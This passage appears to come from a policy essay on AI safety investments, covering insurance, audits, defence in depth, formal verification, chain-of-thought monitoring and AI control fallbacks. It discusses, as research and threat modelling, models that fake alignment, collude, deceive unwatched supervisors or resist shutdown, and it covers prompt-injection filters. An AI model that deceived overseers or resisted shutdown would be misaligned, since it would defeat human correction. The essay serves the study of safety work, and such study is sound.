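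Specialist policies fill part of the gap. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered AI systems that perform worse than promised since 2018. In 2025 the Toronto firm Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a chatbot becomes much less accurate than it was in an initial assessment. Insurers that use tests to set prices need less data on past claims, but the tests can become outdated too.

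The AI Underwriting Company, a startup in which Ralston's fund has invested, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard covers security, safety, reliability and data handling, and companies need outside testing to be certified. The company revises it every quarter, which suits a fast-changing technology better than a checklist that stays the same for years.

Insurers also have a reason to notice when a safety tool stops working, because they pay for the losses, while an auditor gets the same fee either way. But a policy protects the public only up to its limit and only against harms the customer is liable for. The state laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A $10 million policy would cover less than 1% of that damage, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for preventing a catastrophe.

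### When a required tool stops working

Critics worry that mandatory audits will remain in force after they stop being useful, and that companies will have to keep paying for tools that no longer work. This has happened in computer security, where organisations for years made people change their passwords regularly, although many responded by choosing weak, predictable ones. NIST advised against the practice in 2017, but for years afterwards the payment card industry's security standard still required a change every 90 days.

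A similar rule for AI might require every lab to monitor its models' chain of thought. That would be sensible while models write down their important reasoning. If models stopped, labs would still pay for the monitoring, auditors would still confirm that it was running, and the public would get false reassurance. The firms selling the monitoring would also have money and a strong motive to lobby against changing the rule.

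Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, recognise that acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. They favour SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own protections and the government checks their claims. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

SB 53 doesn't require a specific safety tool, so a lab can replace chain-of-thought monitoring with something better, as long as it updates its framework and publishes its reasons within 30 days. But a lab can also use this process to weaken its protections. For example, Anthropic's removal of its pause commitments would have been legal with a published justification.

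Legislators can reduce that problem by requiring a result. For example, a law could require a lab to prevent a skilled outside team, using the best models available, from stealing its model parameters during a month of attempts. The test would get harder as attackers improved, and the lab could choose any defence that passed. A rule requiring a filter that blocks 95% of a fixed list of attacks would go out of date much sooner.

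*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends firmer rules, with baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and use, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. State standards would stop labs from choosing easy targets for themselves, but they would also be more likely to become outdated, especially if they specified methods.

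Some results are too hard to measure, such as whether a model would deceive its supervisors when it thought nobody was watching. In such cases, legislators may have to require a particular method, and they could make the requirement expire unless renewed. Even a two-year term, which is short for a law, would be long at the current pace of AI progress.

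## What makes a safety investment hold its value

A safety investment holds its value only if the protection survives the next capability shift or the money buys something that will still be useful afterwards. Steady demand isn't enough, because a legal requirement can keep money coming in for a tool that no longer protects anyone.

### Protections that fail for different reasons

Nuclear plants have several safety systems because any one of them can fail. Engineers call this defence in depth, and AI labs now describe their own safety work in the same way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the risk of disaster depends on whether protections fail together. Suppose a developer has ten protections that each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1¹⁰, or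 one in ten billion. If all ten always fail together, the chance is one in ten, and paying for the other nine protections added no safety.

Real protections probably fall somewhere in between, but even a small shared weakness can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a capability jump that defeats all ten protections, and their other failures are independent. Each protection still fails 10% of the time overall, but the chance that all ten fail is about 2%, which is 200 million times the one in ten billion chance if all failures were independent. An eleventh protection with the same weakness would leave the risk at about 2%, while one without it would cut the risk to about 1% even if it failed half the time.

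Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes, conditions in which a technique has a real chance of failing to keep a system safe. Five concern how models develop and behave. Models might gain capability very fast, pretend from early in training to share their developers' goals, collude with one another, become broadly harmful after narrow training on data such as insecure code, or behave well only in situations like those in training. The other two are that safety costs more than developers will pay and that checking a task is not much easier than doing it.

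RLHF, AI feedback, debate and weak-to-strong training all rely on a judge or supervisor. The other three techniques work differently:

- In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Developers train a stronger system on the combined result and repeat the process.
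- Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.

The table gives Dung and Mai's verdicts on extreme or sudden capability gains.

| Technique | Does it hold up? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | People can't judge work far beyond their own ability |
| AI feedback | No | Nobody has shown that it works when the judge is much weaker than the model |
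| Weak-to-strong training | No | After a large jump, the old model may be too weak to supervise the new one |
| Debate | No | At some level of ability, people could no longer follow the arguments |
| Representation engineering | Yes | It acts on a model's internals, however capable the model is |
| Scientist AI | Unclear | A very capable system might develop goals anyway |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | People split up the tasks, which controls what skills the AI learns |

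Dung and Mai mark Scientist AI as unclear in their table, but in the text they count capability gains among its failure modes. They note that even a system without goals might manipulate people or help someone misuse it. Their text and table are also inconsistent on whether iterated amplification is vulnerable to deception and collusion.

Dung and Mai ran no experiments to reach these verdicts, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. They know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, so the "yes" for that technique is untested. The "yes" for representation engineering may be too generous, since they also say the technique could fail if important behaviour isn't linked to stable patterns inside the model.

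Dung and Mai's most useful finding for a funder is that RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap but share almost all their failure modes. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer failure modes, but labs in a race are unlikely to choose them because they are expensive or would produce less capable systems. Dung and Mai suggest public funding for such methods. They also want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, which share only one of the seven weaknesses in the paper's table.

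Dung and Mai left out monitoring and safety tests, which make up much of what firms sell. A buyer can partly check those products for shared weaknesses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, about 1% of attacks should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second filter adds very little. But a test with today's attacks can't show whether the next model would defeat both filters.

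### Tools that improve as models do

Capability shifts are less of a threat to tools that stronger models improve, such as formal verification. An engineer using this method writes down a property that a program should have, such as never crashing, and proves mathematically that the program has it for every allowed input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Formal verification is decades old but was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

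Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any crashes it. Claude proved that 239 of these test programs would exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. A small program in the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

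The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other bugs, so a library could still return a wrong answer or crash on a 65 MB file. Claude patched bugs it found along the way, so some of the proofs cover a corrected version of the code. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs it failed to prove, so the method doesn't yet work on everything.

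Other teams are extending the method to more common chips and more complicated properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering the whole run of a Linux program on x86. That architecture is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs of key security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The team's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

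Users don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. AI feedback and debate lack this advantage, since a capable model might persuade the judge. If its assumptions are right, a proof that software can't crash also holds against attackers with better models.

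The assumptions behind a proof can be wrong, however. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people still have to trust the definitions and the models of the chip and Linux, and that a mistake in any of these can undermine the proof. Even seL4 had bugs after extensive peer review, and AI is now producing far more proofs than reviewers can study. Keles wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have proved. *who watches the watchers* describes a case from April 2026 in which AI agents had built a file-compression program and proved it correct, but the software underneath it, which the proof didn't cover, had a bug.

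Proofs have a further limit in AI safety, because nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" as a property of compiled code. They could still strengthen the software that confines an agent, which would be valuable after the break-ins of 2026.

Better models also find more bugs, but people have struggled to keep up with reviewing and fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in an academic benchmark to over 85% in less than two years. Claude found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, but people could review only about 6,000 of them. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Some reports were recent, and maintainers may have made fixes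 that Anthropic hadn't heard about. Still, a tool can't benefit fully from better models if a person has to handle each result.

Selling a protection that gets better as models improve can still be a bad business. Anthropic is offering its bug scanner free to open-source projects, which leaves little room for a startup that sells the same service using Claude.

### Assets that outlast the tool

Trained people, incident data, access agreements and secure computing can remain useful after a particular tool fails. Suppose a firm spends $1 million on a detector that loses value exponentially at a rate of 2 a year, and another $1 million on incident records that lose value at a rate of 0.3 a year. After two years, the detector is worth about $18,000 and the records about $550,000.

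How long incident data stays useful depends on what the records contain. The exact wording of an attack soon goes out of date, because attackers can change it and new models respond differently. An explanation of why the attack worked stays useful longer. For example, "the agent could read a password it didn't need" will be a useful warning for as long as agents use passwords.

An agreement that gives outside testers access to a lab's models can take months of legal work. It keeps its value if it covers every future model, but an agreement limited to one named model is of little use once the lab replaces that model.

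Secure computing means servers that, for example, let testers study a model's parameters without being able to copy them. The chips become outdated within a few years, but the building, procedures and experienced staff last longer. All three need steady spending, because better models also help attackers.

People are the most adaptable of these assets, as Palo Alto Networks seems to have recognised when it bought Protect AI. But AI may soon be able to do part of their work. Skill at choosing problems and judging results looks safer from automation than skill at running experiments.

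Nesov argues in *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that unfinished research can also hold its value, because people could give it to later AI systems as a starting point. This is plausible if those systems are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. But the systems might quickly find the same ideas themselves, or be too untrustworthy to use.

The main danger is that an asset will only seem to hold its value through a shift in AI capability, as Chegg's answer library did. One test is whether anyone in a different business would pay for the asset today. Garmin's engineering passed because it was also useful in boats and aircraft. The test works less well for public goods such as a collection of accident reports, which can save lives even if nobody would buy it.

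### Methods in reserve

Dung and Mai also recommend keeping some methods ready for when conditions change. For example, it isn't yet clear whether AI systems trained with today's methods will come to resist shutdown. If they do, labs will want another way to train them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed one that would produce "POST agents", which have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent might prefer earning $5 to earning $3 before a shutdown at noon, but it wouldn't prefer a shutdown at midnight to one at noon. It should therefore have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

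*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) proposes a fallback for chain-of-thought monitoring. While models' reasoning is readable and accurate, labs should rely mainly on detailed monitoring of the models' reasoning and actions. If the reasoning stops being readable, labs should switch to forms of AI control that don't depend on it. In both cases, the other method would remain as a second line of defence. To delay the switch, Hobbhahn would accept up to twice the cost in normal uses, and up to five times in high-stakes ones, for models with more understandable reasoning.

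A reserve method, kept ready in case the current one fails, works like insurance. Suppose a lab spends $1 million a year on the reserve, its current method has a 20% chance of failing each year, and a replacement would avoid $10 million of harm after a failure. The reserve is then worth $2 million a year on average, twice its cost. If it works only half the time when needed, it breaks even. A method that exists only in a paper is therefore a poor reserve, and regular tests on current models are an important part of the cost.

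The lab also has to notice in time that it should switch. Anthropic has admitted that it recognised an acceleration in its own research only afterwards, and a gradual loss of readable reasoning could be just as easy to miss. Switching can also be slow. A lab can apply AI control to a model it already has, but it would need to train a model differently to get a POST agent. In a close race, managers might decide not to wait.

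### When to do the work

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when people should work on dangers that may be decades away. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find out that it wasn't the dangerous kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. People who work later can aim better because they know more about the danger.

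Ord also gives several reasons to start early. Correcting a mistaken direction helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training or anything else that makes people permanently more effective. Early work can also attract more workers, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has stages that must be done in order, though Ord was least sure how much this matters.

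As a rough guess, Ord thought it quite plausible that early research on a specific problem had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. Ord advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the following decade and doing more of the specific research after that. General resources such as money and political influence are worth building early because people can use them on whatever turns out to matter.

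That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule more of the effort should now go into specific research. This research is also easier to target than it was in 2014, because researchers can now study agents that actually deceive the people checking them. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Although this is a company's goal and not a forecast, a programme that takes ten years to train new researchers looks riskier now than it did in 2014.

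Hobbhahn planned for a much shorter period, in which AI could replace a top researcher at a lab in 2027. The plan's two minimum goals are that labs keep their models' parameters secure and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming against them. That AI would then do much of the remaining work, perhaps doing a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year. Hobbhahn assumed labs would keep racing and accept a delay of at most three months.

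The dates in Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* now look slightly early. Hobbhahn expected AI to do eight-hour machine-learning tasks reliably in 2026, but OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. A reader objected that the plan assumes governments won't react in time, which excludes work to make them react well. Three US states have since passed laws on frontier AI, although none would stop the AI race.

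Dempsey (2026), an investor, makes the most urgent claim in *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, written soon after Anthropic dropped its pause commitments in February. The essay argues that safety advocates had roughly a year before share offerings and competition made it impossible to build safety into the industry. Labs listen to their researchers because they are hard to replace, but Dempsey thinks safety talent may be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, and therefore recommends building safety into things that will outlast goodwill, such as certification, service contracts and liability for failures.

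Anthropic did go public within the year, as Dempsey expected. But Illinois passed its audit law in July, and governments can still regulate companies after they go public, so "permanently impossible" is too strong. Researchers may also have had less power to begin with than the essay suggests. Hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models, but the US government still labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. Dempsey's advice on contracts and liability is sensible even if the deadline is wrong.

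It would be a mistake to work as if the shortest timeline were certain. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a timeline is from how much good a grant would do if that timeline came true. Suppose a short timeline has a 25% chance and a long one 75%, and a grant would do three times as much good under the short one. The two cases then contribute equally to the grant's expected value, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Ord's *Broad Timelines* likewise recommends planning for deep uncertainty with a portfolio of different kinds of work.

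### Tools that only need to last a while

A short-lived tool can be a good investment if the danger is short-lived too. In Hobbhahn's plan, today's monitoring and control methods need to work only until labs have an AI they can trust to help build something better. Similarly, restricting access to a model with strong hacking skills only has to give defenders a few months to prepare.

Suppose a lab needs a monitor to work for the next 15 months. A monitor with an expected life of two years has about a 54% chance of lasting that long. If the lab runs two such monitors and they fail independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one will last. Building a monitor quickly matters more than making it elegant, because one that took a year to build would protect the lab for only the last three months.

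A firm may not earn back the cost of a temporary tool before the critical period ends, so a lab or a foundation might have to pay for it upfront, knowing it will be worth nothing later. The larger risk is that the critical period lasts longer than expected. If no trustworthy AI researcher has been developed by then, the lab will still be relying on a monitor it built to last a year. Whoever pays for a temporary tool should set a date for retesting it and start work on its replacement before that date.

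### Questions to ask before investing

A funder can turn these arguments into questions about a particular investment. The table applies these questions to a bank's filter for blocking prompt injection before it reaches the bank's chatbot, and to a confidential system for labs and other companies to report AI incidents and near misses.

| Question | Prompt filter | Incident-reporting system |
|---|---|---|
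| What has to stay true? | Models remain vulnerable, and new attacks resemble old ones | People notice incidents and are willing to report them |
| Do better models help it? | Yes, but they help attackers too | Yes, by sorting and comparing reports, though they can also write false ones |
| What is likely to fail with it? | Other filters trained on similar attacks | Monitoring, since nobody can report what nobody noticed |
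| How would anyone know it had failed? | Regular tests, or a successful attack | Fewer reports, though that could also mean fewer incidents |
| What does adapting it take? | New attack data and retraining | New categories and some training for analysts |
| What remains if it is stranded? | Attack data and skilled staff | Past reports, analysts and working relationships |
| Is it useful soon enough? | Yes, within days or weeks | Slowly, as reports accumulate |
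| Who pays if customers leave? | Probably nobody | A government or an industry group |

The filter does badly on most of these questions, but it may still be a good purchase for the bank. If it costs $20,000 to install and saves $10,000 a month after fees, it pays for itself in two months. Even if its expected life is only six months, it has about a 72% chance of lasting those two. The bank should avoid a five-year contract and pay someone other than the vendor to test the filter regularly. An investor in the vendor needs the filter to stay useful for much longer, and absorption could prevent that.

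Aviation offers a good precedent for the reporting system. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from US pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The system has stayed useful through several generations of aircraft because it collects accounts of what went wrong, whatever the technology. People who report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them a reason to come forward.

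An AI version would be harder to run. There are only a few frontier labs, so readers could often guess which one a report came from. A lab about to sell shares might prefer not to report incidents at all. Agents could also produce more incidents than analysts can read, much as Claude found more flaws than people could review. Organisers would need to collect near misses that the law doesn't cover and protect the people who report them.

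A foundation could reasonably fund the reporting system for the long term, since its records should become more useful as they grow. But the filter might block an attack on the bank's chatbot this month, which the reporting system won't do.
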